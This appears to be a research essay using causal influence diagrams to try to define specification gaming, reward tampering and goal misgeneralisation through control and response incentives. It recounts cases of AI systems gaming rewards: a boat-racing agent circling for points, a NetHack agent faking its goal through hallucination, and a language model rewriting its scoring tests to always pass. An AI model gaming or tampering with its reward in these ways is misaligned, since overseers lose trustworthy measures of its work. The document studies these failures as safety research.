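# Control and response incentives as definitions of specification gaming and reward tampering

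## What are causal influence diagrams, and which three failures are to be defined?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent can decide, what information it has when deciding, how its decision affects the world, and which quantity it maximises. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to identify which parts of the world a capable system would gain by influencing and which parts it would have to react to. These are the system's incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the two most relevant concepts here. An instrumental control incentive concerns whether an agent can influence its utility through a given variable. A response incentive concerns which changes in the environment affect an optimal decision.

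This vocabulary might capture three well-known failures of AI systems. In specification gaming, a system scores well on its stated objective without doing the intended task. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that produces the score. In goal misgeneralisation, it becomes skilled through training but pursues the wrong goal. These failures are easier to recognise from examples than to define. Defining them in terms of incentives would let a designer look for them in a diagram before building anything. Whether such definitions work depends on what the diagram includes.

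### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

The diagrams rest on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. In *Causality: a brief introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues draw an arrow from a sprinkler to grass, because turning on the sprinkler today makes the grass greener tomorrow, but making the grass greener does not affect the sprinkler. A causal graph consists of such arrows, with no loops, and a probability distribution for each variable given the variables that point to it. In their example, the sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green if the sprinkler is on, and has a 30% chance of turning green if it is off.

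The probability of green grass is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. A passer-by who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to 0.3 / 0.51, or about 59%. A gardener who lays green turf learns nothing about the sprinkler, so her probability stays at 30%. Laying the turf is an intervention, written do(grass = green). An intervention replaces the mechanism that normally sets one variable and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The joint probabilities are the same for both people, so the difference comes only from the direction of the arrow.

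A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. Answering it takes a more detailed model, a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its parents and of background variables that contain all the randomness. Hammond and colleagues make rain the background variable, again with a probability of 30%. The sprinkler now runs exactly when it is not raining, and the grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. If we see the sprinkler running over a green lawn, we can ask whether the lawn would still be green had someone switched the sprinkler off. The running sprinkler shows that it is not raining. With no rain and the sprinkler off, the grass would not be green.

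Experiments do not always settle counterfactual questions. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with two models of a lawn. In the first, 90% of lawns are healthy only when the sprinkler is on, and the other 10% only when it is off. In the second, 80% need the sprinkler, 10% are healthy regardless and 10% die regardless. (Carey prints 90% for the lawns that need the sprinkler and 5% for each of the other groups, but those figures do not quite match the first model's results, so they are corrected here.) In both models, 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off, so no experiment with the sprinkler can tell the models apart. But they disagree about what would have happened to a healthy lawn if its sprinkler had been off. In the first model it would certainly have been unhealthy, while in the second it had a one in nine chance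 of being healthy anyway. This matters because the definition of an instrumental control incentive relies on counterfactuals.

### Putting an agent in the graph

A CID includes the gardener, whom Hammond and colleagues call Mr Jones. He sees whether it is raining, decides whether to run the sprinkler, and wants green grass. The sprinkler becomes a decision node and the greenness of the grass a utility node, which must take numerical values. Rain is an ordinary variable. The arrow from rain to sprinkler is an information link, which means that Mr Jones knows whether it is raining when he decides. All the other arrows represent causal influence.

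A policy is a rule that picks the decision given whatever the information links supply. An optimal policy gives the highest expected sum of the utility nodes, and there may be several. In this garden Mr Jones must run the sprinkler on dry days, but on wet days the grass turns green whatever he does, so any policy that waters on dry days is optimal.

The graph by itself contains no numbers, so Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) define a structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. A SCIM consists of a CID, a set of background variables with their probabilities, and a function for every node except the decision. A policy supplies the missing function and makes the SCIM an ordinary structural causal model, from which one can compute expected utilities and counterfactuals.

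Many SCIMs can share one graph and still differ in their incentives. Suppose green grass gives Mr Jones a utility of 1 and brown grass 0, and it rains on 30% of days. Watering only on dry days gives him an average utility of 1, and so does watering every day, so he can ignore the rain and lose nothing. Now suppose each watering reduces his utility by 0.2. Watering every day gives him 0.8, while watering only on dry days gives him 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86 on average and is now the only optimal policy. The graph is the same, but in the second model his decision has to depend on the weather. Usually, a particular model is said to *have* an incentive, and a graph is said to *admit* one if some model with that graph has it.

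An arrow means that one variable may depend on another, but does not guarantee that it does. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can show the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), the researchers who began this line of work describe the theory as giving up some detail for elegance, since it considers only the structure of the interaction and not the exact probabilities. In return, anyone can check for a possible incentive by tracing arrows.

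### From advice to prediction

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which, as Carey recounts, aimed to help people make better decisions. The analyst draws the client's problem as a diagram, solves it and recommends the best choice. AI safety researchers instead use the diagrams to predict what a system will do. They write the system's training objective into the utility node, solve the diagram and treat the optimal policy as a forecast of its behaviour. Carey and colleagues call the forecast imperfect, but the method is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, only the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals.

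In decision analysis, the utility node represents the client's own stated preferences, and if she states them badly she gets bad advice. For a trained system, the node can mislead in two ways. It may fail to match the intended utility, which is what the designer wanted, or it may fail to match what the system actually pursues once trained. The first mismatch does not undermine a forecast made from the diagram, since an optimiser of a bad objective is still an optimiser, but the second does.

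### Gaming, tampering and misgeneralisation

Specification gaming belongs to the first kind of mismatch. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the other common name, reward hacking, retells the best-known case. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that it reflected progress towards finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. The fault lay in the objective, because the score was a poor proxy (a measurable stand-in) for what the researchers wanted.

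In reward tampering, the objective may be sound, but the agent interferes with the process that applies it, which Everitt and colleagues call the reward process. Its central part is the implemented reward function, typically a computer program that turns information about the state of the world into the number the agent receives as reward. An agent can tamper by altering that program, influencing the feedback that trains or updates it, or corrupting the information that reaches it. When Everitt and colleagues wrote, they thought that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. Language models now provide clear examples, at least in test set-ups. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that a model given write access to the environment that scored its code rewrote the test function, replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. It is less clear how readily models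 tamper when they aren't deliberately given such access. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which models trained on increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, but in less than 1% of cases and after an artificial course of training.

Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude gaming from reward tampering. Unlike the boat, the coding model changed its scoring program. Other cases are harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change appearance at random, until one next to it looked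 like the Oracle. The reward function checked for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so it gave the reward. Dharna and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the agent also falsified the information the reward function relied on, which is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' description.

Goal misgeneralisation is the second kind of mismatch, and it can occur when nothing is wrong with the objective or the reward process. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training it had a partner, an expert bot that knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent earned reward only for the correct order, but following the expert meant visiting the spheres in that order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The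 agent kept following its partner, steering skilfully around obstacles and collecting negative rewards, although it could observe those rewards. Shah and colleagues call this a failure of goal because the agent was still competent. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability.

The system in the spheres example learned the wrong goal. Ward, Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*. Reward hacking exploits a misspecified objective, while misgeneralisation extrapolates possibly correct feedback in unintended ways. Better labels do not remove the ambiguity about which goal a system learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The system might learn to predict correctness,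 or to predict what a human engineer would say, and these predictions differ only on code designed to fool the engineer. The same paper observes that earlier results on predicting an agent's decisions in new situations take its utility function as given and fixed, and a standard CID also does this.

### What a definition should achieve

Informal descriptions have helped the field make a lot of progress. Laidlaw says of specification gaming in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that "you kind of know it when you see it". But people recognize it only after it has happened, as with the boat circling the lagoon, and they disagree about cases like the hallucinated Oracle.

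A formal definition should at least include the clear cases. Nobody would have reason to adopt a definition of gaming that excluded the boat example, or a definition of tampering that excluded the rewritten test, even if the mathematics were elegant.

A definition should also exclude ordinary good performance, which is difficult if it is built on incentives. Mr Jones influences the grass because he wants it to be green. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess player, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. Both exert control for the sake of utility without doing anything wrong, and a definition that included them would include every competent agent.

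Finally, someone other than its inventor should be able to check a definition from stated inputs. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward function leads to poor performance according to the true reward function. Their definition takes both reward functions as inputs. A CID that shows only the training objective contains just one of them, so a definition of gaming based on that CID must specify where the other comes from. The choice of variables is also an input. If the modeller of the coding experiment draws no node for the test function, the diagram cannot show that the model could gain by rewriting that function.

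## What exactly are control and response incentives?

A small model illustrates the incentive concepts in *Agent Incentives*. A recommender system chooses a post for a user whose interest, I, is either a or b with equal probability. The system sees I before deciding. Its decision, D, has two parts: a topic (a or b) and a tone (calm or provocative). A provocative post sets the user's opinion, O, to 1, and a calm post sets it to 0. The utility, U, is the number of clicks. The system gets 1 click if the topic matches the interest, plus 2 × O clicks. So the diagram has an information link from I to D, an arrow from D to O, and arrows from I, D and O to U.

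The only optimal policy is to match the topic and be provocative, which always earns 3 clicks. *Agent Incentives* discusses a similar recommender, without the numbers. The recommender's designers want clicks, but they do not want the system to get them by manipulating people's opinions.

### Value of information and value of control

Two of the concepts come from decision analysis and are decades old. The value of information of a variable X is the best expected utility the agent can achieve if it sees X before deciding, minus the best it can achieve otherwise. In Carey's example, a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin first raises the player's expected earnings from 0.5 to 1, so the coin's value of information is 0.5. In the recommender model, a system that could not see the user's interest would still provoke, but would match the topic only half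 the time. It would average 2.5 clicks instead of 3, so the interest also has a value of information of 0.5. The concept applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since an agent cannot observe the consequences of a decision before making it.

Value of control is the gain from being able to set a variable. Formally, the agent chooses a policy π and also a new rule g for X, which may use only the variables that already point to X. X has positive value of control if

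max over π and g of E[U] > max over π of E[U],

where the right-hand side leaves X's original rule in place. The coin-guesser would gain 0.5 from control too, by always laying the coin heads up.

The opinion O has no value of control in the recommender model, because the system already sets it to 1 by being provocative, so direct control would add nothing to the 3 clicks. If provocation worked on only 80% of users, the optimal policy would earn 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 clicks on average, and control over O would add the other 0.4. Value of control therefore measures how much the agent would gain from control beyond what it already has. A variable can have value of control even if the agent has no influence over it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that Mr Jones might value controlling the weather, though nothing he does with his sprinkler affects it.

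### Response incentives

A response incentive concerns the variables that an optimal decision depends on. A policy responds to X if some intervention setting X to a value x changes the decision in at least one setting ε of the background variables:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

X has a response incentive if *every* optimal policy responds to an intervention on X. The intervention changes the inputs to the agent's existing policy, but the agent does not learn of the intervention and reconsider its policy.

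If we change a user's interest from a to b, the recommender's optimal policy changes the topic to b. A policy that ignored the interest would get half a click less on average and would not be optimal, so the interest has a response incentive. By contrast, the rain had no response incentive when Mr Jones's water was free, because watering every day was also optimal.

An agent can respond to a variable that it never sees. In another example from *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, which affects their education and, in turn, their grade. Gender doesn't affect the grade, so an accurate predictor has to use the school, and its prediction would change if a different race had led the applicant to a different school. *Agent Incentives* proves that a sensitive attribute such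 as race has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change the decision.

Race has no value of information here, because once the predictor knows the school, learning the applicant's race would not improve the prediction. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the prediction no longer depends on race, but knowing race would now improve it. So a variable can affect an optimal decision without being worth knowing, and the reverse is also possible.

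### Finding the useless observations

A response incentive on X can exist only if the diagram has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to the decision, but such a path does not guarantee the incentive. For example, the grade predictor takes each applicant's gender as an input, but gender carries no information about grades, so an optimal predictor can ignore it. Researchers identify such useless observations with d-separation, a rule for determining from a causal graph whether one variable can carry information about another, given what is already known.

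The rule applies to each group of three neighbouring variables along a path, whichever direction we travel. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) takes an example from Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm may lead a security company to call.

- In a chain, such as burglar → alarm → call, the ends are informative about each other until we know the middle. Once we know that the alarm rang, the call tells us nothing more about burglars.
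- In a fork, one cause has two effects. Physical activity raises both a person's step count and their fitness, so the step count is informative about fitness, unless we already know how active the person is.
- A collider, such as burglar → alarm ← earthquake, works the other way round. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated until we hear the alarm. Then news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Hearing from the security company has a similar effect, because the call is a consequence of the alarm.

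A path carries information only if none of these groups blocks it. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are d-separated, and neither gives any information about the other in any model with that graph.

An observation is useless, or "nonrequisite", if it is d-separated from every utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends a calorie intake to maximise a user's fitness. The system observes a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of the distance walked, which the tracker calculates from the step count alone. The path from the step count to fitness is open because it runs through physical activity, which the system cannot observe. The path from the estimated distance is blocked because it runs back through the step count, which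 the system does observe, so the estimate cannot improve the recommendation.

*Agent Incentives* defines the minimal reduction of a graph as the graph that remains after deleting the information links from all useless observations. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision D. It admits positive value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. To test for positive value of information, we add a link from X to D and check that X is not a useless observation in the resulting graph.

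The proof of the response criterion relies on the fact that an agent loses nothing by ignoring useless observations. Any optimal policy can be modified to assume a fixed possible value for each useless observation, whatever the agent actually observes. The new policy is also optimal, and it does not respond to anything that can reach the decision only through the deleted links. A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond, so this one policy rules it out. In the other direction, if a path from X survives, one can build a model where the agent gets a utility of 1 by matching a hidden coin, and can work out how the coin landed only with information that comes through X. An intervention that destroys this information would reduce the expected utility to 0, so it must change the decision.

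### Instrumental control incentives

The recommender provokes users because their opinions affect clicks. Value of control did not detect this because the system already had all the control it could use. The instrumental control incentive was designed to detect influence an agent already has. It depends on what the utility would be in an impossible situation where X alone responds to a different decision, while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made.

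Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing only the first copy changes utility, the agent's influence through X matters.

To compute the answer, we first fix what the agent sees (the decision context, c) and let an optimal policy choose. We then work out the value X would have had under some alternative decision d, which we write as X_d. Finally, we set X to that value, keep the original decision, and recompute the utility. The result, U(X_d), is called a nested counterfactual, because the value we insert is itself the answer to a "what if" question. There is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on X in context c if, for every optimal policy π,

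E_π[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E_π[U | c].

Suppose the user's interest is a. The optimal policy shows a provocative post on a and earns 3 clicks. If it showed a calm post instead, the opinion would be 0. Combining that opinion with the post actually shown gives 1 click, because the topic still matches but the 2 extra clicks disappear. Since 1 ≠ 3, there is an ICI on O, even though O has no value of control.

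The interest has no ICI because the system cannot affect it, and the opinion has no response incentive because it comes after the decision. With a single decision, no variable can have both incentives. It would need a path to the decision and a path back from it, which would form a loop, and the diagrams do not allow loops.

The formula does not specify how to choose d. It cannot mean every possible d, because the two sides are equal when d is the decision the policy makes anyway. It must mean some d, but it is unclear whether the same d has to work for every optimal policy. Suppose an agent picks 1 or 2, X copies its choice, and the agent gets a payoff of 1 if X equals the choice. Both choices are optimal. If the agent picks 1, it loses the payoff when X is given the value it would have had under 2. If the agent picks 2, it loses the payoff when X is given the value it would have had under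 1. No single d works for both policies, but the agent's effect on X matters whichever number it picks, so it seems best to let d vary with the policy and count this as an ICI.

The formula also uses "≠" rather than "<", so the influence does not have to benefit the agent. Suppose a provocative tone added 2 clicks, but the resulting change in opinion removed half a click. The system would still provoke, earning 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5 clicks. It would have earned 3 if the opinion had stayed as it would have been after a calm post. There is an ICI on the opinion, although the system would do better without changing it. The word "instrumental" suggests a means to an end, but here the change in opinion is a side effect that reduces clicks.

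### What a path can show

The graphical criterion for an ICI is simpler than the definition. A single-decision diagram admits an ICI on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X (D → … → X → … → U).

*Agent Incentives* proves that the criterion is sound, meaning that if it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive. If there is no path from D to X, changing the decision does not change X, and if there is no path from X to U, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases U(X_d) equals U for every policy and every setting of the background variables, so their expectations are equal.

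The criterion is also complete, meaning that it rules out an ICI whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. To prove this, we construct a model with the incentive for any graph that has such a path. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, the rest of the path would copy that value, and the utility would be 0.

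That model is artificial, and nothing guarantees that the real system resembles it. We can remove the recommender's ICI without changing the graph. Suppose that a change in opinion makes half of users click 2 more times and the other half 2 fewer times (counting negative clicks as complaints), and that the system cannot tell which users are which. The arrow from O to U remains, but the average effect is zero, so the expected utility is 1 with either tone and there is no ICI. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, although a missing path does rule one out. Carey notes that nobody has established how often the incentive is present when the path is. He suggests that a result might resemble the one for d-separation, where variables that are not d-separated are dependent in almost all models.

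Even a conclusion that there is no incentive depends on the diagram being correct. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a variable X that copies the decision D, with a utility U of X + D. Someone who only recorded what happened under each policy could also write the utility as 2 × D and leave out the arrow from X to U. Both diagrams fit the records perfectly, but only the correct one shows the ICI on X.

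If the diagram is right, though, designers can remove an incentive by removing an arrow. Suppose we reward the recommender only for matching the topic. The arrow from O to U disappears, and the optimal utility is 1 whatever value we give to the opinion, so the ICI is gone. *Agent Incentives* proposes a similar change to its own recommender, rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. This works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would have clicked on. If its predictions reflect the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the path from posts through opinions to reward returns. Later work generalises the idea as path-specific objectives.

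### How the concept changed

Instead of the ICI, the 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues defined an "observation incentive" and an "intervention incentive", which correspond to value of information and value of control. An agent had an intervention incentive on X if it could do better by choosing both a policy and a new rule for X than with its best policy alone. The incentive was direct if changing X improved the utility without going through the decision, and indirect if it gave the agent better information. Improving the fitness tracker's firmware, for example, would help only indirectly, by making the step count more accurate.

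An intervention incentive on something the agent cannot affect is hard to interpret as a prediction. Everitt and colleagues give the example of gravity, which we may wish were weaker but can do little about. They suggest that an intervention incentive on a variable X indicates an instrumental goal only if X comes after the decision.

Carey and colleagues' 2020 paper introduced the "control incentive", which became the "instrumental control incentive" in 2021. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain that the longer name emphasises control as an instrumental goal rather than a side effect. The two older concepts went back to their traditional names.

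The logic changed along with the names. The 2019 definition requires that there *exist* a combination of policy and intervention that beats every ordinary policy, where the intervention is a new power that the agent uses as well as it can. The 2021 definition adds no such power and requires that, in the given context, the influence through X make a difference under *every* policy that is already optimal. A variable can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. Gravity can have value of control without an ICI, and the recommender's opinion variable has an ICI without value of control. At the level of graphs, however, any diagram that admits an ICI on a variable also admits value of control for it, since the path from the variable to the utility is part of the path from the decision. The indirect kind of incentive also disappears, because a variable that comes after the only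 decision cannot provide information for it.

Carey later extended the definitions of both new incentives from single variables to sets of variables. A set can have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) if at least one member lies on a path from the decision to the utility. Related work on intention uses a different test but has the same graphical criterion.

### Influence as a side effect

Rewarding the recommender only for matching topics removes the ICI on opinions, but the system may still change them. Calm and provocative posts now earn the same reward, so an optimal policy can use either. If users also enjoy a provocative tone and click 0.2 times more, whether or not it changes their opinion, then every optimal policy is provocative and every user's opinion changes. There is still no ICI, because the opinion has no effect on clicks. Carey describes a realistic version, in which persuasive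 videos happen to be the ones that users preferred to click on before the videos changed their preferences.

His impact incentive covers such cases. To define it, we choose a baseline policy, a way to measure the distance between two values of X, and a threshold above zero. There is an impact incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected distance between X and its value under the baseline policy exceeds the threshold. (As printed, Carey's definition applies only to variables that the decision does *not* affect, but this must be a slip, since his theorem requires the opposite.) If the baseline policy is always to show calm posts, the opinion is 0 under the baseline and 1 under every optimal policy. If we use the ordinary difference as the distance, there is an impact incentive on the opinion for any threshold below 1.

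A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if the decision has a directed path to X and a directed path to some utility node. The two paths can be separate. Without a path to utility, the agent would do equally well under every policy, including the baseline, so an optimal policy would not have to change X.

Any variable on a path from the decision to the utility meets this condition, so every diagram that admits an ICI on a variable also admits an impact incentive on it. Carey makes the stronger claim that an impact incentive applies to any variable with an ICI. That does not hold in every individual model if we let d vary with the policy. In the example where the agent picks 1 or 2, there is an ICI but no impact incentive, because all policies are optimal, so any baseline we choose is itself optimal and has zero distance from itself.

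An impact measure is a proposed remedy for side effects that penalizes the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline value. If we subtract the user's opinion from the recommender's utility, a provocative post on the right topic gives a utility of 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2, and a calm one gives 1, so the system now prefers calm posts. But the penalty adds an arrow from the opinion to the utility, and if the opinion took the value a provocative post would have given it, the utility would fall from 1 to 0. Carey observes that the safeguard therefore creates an ICI on the variable it protects, because the agent now controls that variable to keep it where it is. An ICI on a sensitive variable is therefore not always a bad sign.

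Whether an influence counts as a side effect can also depend on how we draw the agent. Carey considers Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward each action will bring in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole system as an agent that maximises its actual reward, the path from its action to the reward passes through the next state of the world, so the diagram admits an ICI on that state. But we can instead draw only the part that picks the action and take the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, not on the next state, so the diagram admits no ICI on the next state, though it still admits an impact incentive. The system is the same in both drawings, and any harm it does to the next state may be just as finely tuned to its reward.

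### Several decisions, and no measure of strength

All the definitions so far assume a single decision, but most agents make many. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to adapt the analysis. The first is to fix the policies for all decisions except one and treat the fixed decisions as part of the environment, but in reality those policies might adapt when circumstances change. The second is to treat the agent's whole policy as one decision made in advance, but then we can't say which of the smaller decisions an incentive belongs to, and the approach does not work with several agents.

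In Carey's combination lock example, whether a decision has an ICI depends on the agent's other decisions. An agent sets two dials, one after the other, and earns 1 if the combination is 9-9. If it has set the first dial to 9, the second decision has an ICI on the second dial, since only a 9 will open the lock. If it has set the first dial to 8, the lock will stay shut whatever it does next, so the second decision has no ICI. Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive, depending on whether it must hold for all policies or only for some, and on whether we consider all possible policies or only optimal ones. The second decision has an ICI under all optimal policies, because they all set the first dial to 9, but not under all possible policies.

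The graphical criteria can still rule out incentives. We replace every decision except one with an ordinary chance variable and apply the single-decision criterion. If the criterion rules out a response, control or impact incentive, then none of the four versions of that incentive can occur at that decision. Carey does not prove the converse for all four. The graph might contain the relevant path even though no model with that graph has, for example, the version that must hold under every possible policy.

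Response incentives and ICIs are either present or absent. They have no strength, unlike value of information and value of control, which are amounts of utility. If we reduced the effect of opinions in the original recommender from 2 clicks to 0.01, the comparison would be between 1 and 1.01, and the ICI would remain. A designer therefore can't tell from the ICI whether the system would go to great lengths to change people's opinions.

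In a fully specified model, we could measure the strength of an incentive by the size of the gap, which is 2 clicks in one case and 0.01 in the other. The gap is harder to measure in a real system because it depends on how a user would react to a provocative post while holding the opinion that a calm post would have left them with, and no user is ever in that position. Experiments may not settle such a counterfactual, as with the two models of the lawn. Carey concludes that measuring the strength of these incentives from realistic data will require either extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

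## Does a control incentive on a proxy define specification gaming?

Nearly every agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on its proxy, including agents that do exactly what their designers want. An ICI on the proxy therefore can't define specification gaming, even though it fits cases like the boat in CoastRunners, which circled the lagoon because this raised its score.

If we substitute the score for X in the definition of an ICI, the test compares the score the optimal policy earns with the score another decision would have earned. The two differ whenever the decision affects the score, so a boat that simply won the race would also have an ICI on its score.

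In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about reinforcement learning in general. Their diagram shows that an ordinary agent, which maximises the sum of its present and future rewards, may have a control incentive on every later state and reward. The theorem holds whatever the designers wanted, whereas the paper's definition of reward hacking requires the agent to earn a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it.

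### Features outside the task

A better proposal is to define gaming as an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a feature that raises the score but isn't part of the task. Ward, Everitt and colleagues come close to this definition when they point out that a recommender system trained on users' feedback may have an ICI on users' preferences, which its designers never asked it to influence.

We can test the proposal on two small models. An assistant answers a question. It can *work*, by checking its answer and keeping it short, or *game*, by padding an answer it hasn't checked. Q is 1 if the answer is correct, and F is 1 if it is long. Working gives Q = 1 and F = 0, while gaming gives Q = 0 and F = 1. The designer cares only about correctness, so the intended utility is Q.

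In the first model, the score is Q + 2F. Working earns 1 and gaming earns 2, so the assistant games the score. In the second model, the score is 2Q + F. Working earns 2 and gaming earns 1, so the assistant works. A definition of gaming should apply to the first assistant but not the second.

To find the ICIs, we give one variable the value it would have had under the other choice, leave everything else as it was, and recompute the score.

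| Score | Optimal choice | Score earned | Score with F from the other choice | Score with Q from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q + 2F | game | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2Q + F | work | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the first model, the padded answer would score 0 + 2 × 0 = 0 if it were short and 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 if it were correct. Both scores differ from its actual score of 2, so there is an ICI on both variables, as there is in the second model. Knowing that length is not part of the task does not help, because the assistant that works also has an ICI on length.

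The two models do differ in the direction of the changes. The gaming assistant benefits from its influence on length, and the working assistant from its influence on correctness. We could therefore count only influence that raises the score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention that separates the models in a similar way. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get it anyway, but he does not intend to destroy the car.

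Under the first score, the assistant would earn 3 from working if working also guaranteed a long answer, which is more than the 2 it earns from gaming. It therefore intends the length. It does not intend the wrong answer, which is a side effect like Alice's car. Under the second score, the assistant intends the correct answer but not its shortness.

But suppose the assistant can also write an answer that is both correct and long. Under the first score this answer gets 3 points, so it is optimal. Its length contributes 2 of those points, and the assistant intends it, yet the designer gets everything they wanted. So even the stricter test would classify perfect performance of the task as specification gaming. The diagram alone doesn't distinguish these cases either, because the graphical criterion for intention is the same as the one for an ICI.

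There is also a more general problem with any definition that uses only the agent's incentives. Suppose the first model stays the same, but the designer wants long answers and does not care whether they are correct. The assistant still pads its answers and has the same incentives, but now it is doing what the designer wants. Such a definition must classify both cases the same way, so it must be wrong about one of them.

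### Gaming without a separate feature

Sometimes there is no suspicious feature to look for. Imagine a delivery robot that can go to the customer's door, go to a neighbour's door or stay at the depot. The designer wants it to go to the customer, but a mistake in the reward table gives 1 point for the customer, 2 for the neighbour and 0 for the depot. The robot goes to the neighbour. The diagram runs from the decision to the location to the score, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on its location. If we swap the rewards for the customer and the neighbour, the robot goes to the customer, and it still has an ICI on its location.

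Everitt and colleagues class tampering with the reward function's inputs as one kind of gaming. An agent can also game a reward function just by visiting states that have an unintended high reward.

This suggests defining gaming by the overvalued states. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), reward hacking occurs when the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some action in some state. That fits the delivery robot, but an overestimate does not always affect behaviour. The score 2Q + F gives a correct short answer 2 points when it is worth 1, and a padded wrong answer 1 point when it is worth 0. Both scores are too high by 1, so the correct answer still scores higher.

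Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction. For the score Q + 2F, the correction is 0 for working and −2 for gaming, which reverses the assistant's choice. For 2Q + F, it is −1 for both, which leaves the choice unchanged. They call a proxy misspecified if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the best possible policy. This definition classifies both models correctly, since the first assistant gets an intended utility of 0 when it could have had 1, and the second gets 1. But a system that did 99% as well as possible would also have a misspecified proxy, and few people would call that gaming.

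### Comparing how two rewards rank policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the proxy and the true reward across all the policies an agent might follow. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. In other words, switching from π to π′ would raise the score and make the true result worse. If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable.

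With the score Q + 2F, switching from working to gaming raises the score from 1 to 2 and lowers the intended utility from 1 to 0, so the pair is hackable. With 2Q + F, the same switch lowers both, so the pair is unhackable. It stays unhackable if the assistant chooses at random between working and gaming, because 2Q + F equals the intended utility plus 1 when those are the only options.

The score 2Q + F becomes hackable if the assistant has a third option, which is to *idle* by giving a short, unchecked, wrong answer (Q = 0, F = 0). Always gaming has an average score of 1 and an intended utility of 0. Working 40% of the time and idling otherwise has an average score of 0.8 and an intended utility of 0.4. The first policy therefore has a higher score but a lower intended utility than the second. But an assistant that maximises this score still works every time.

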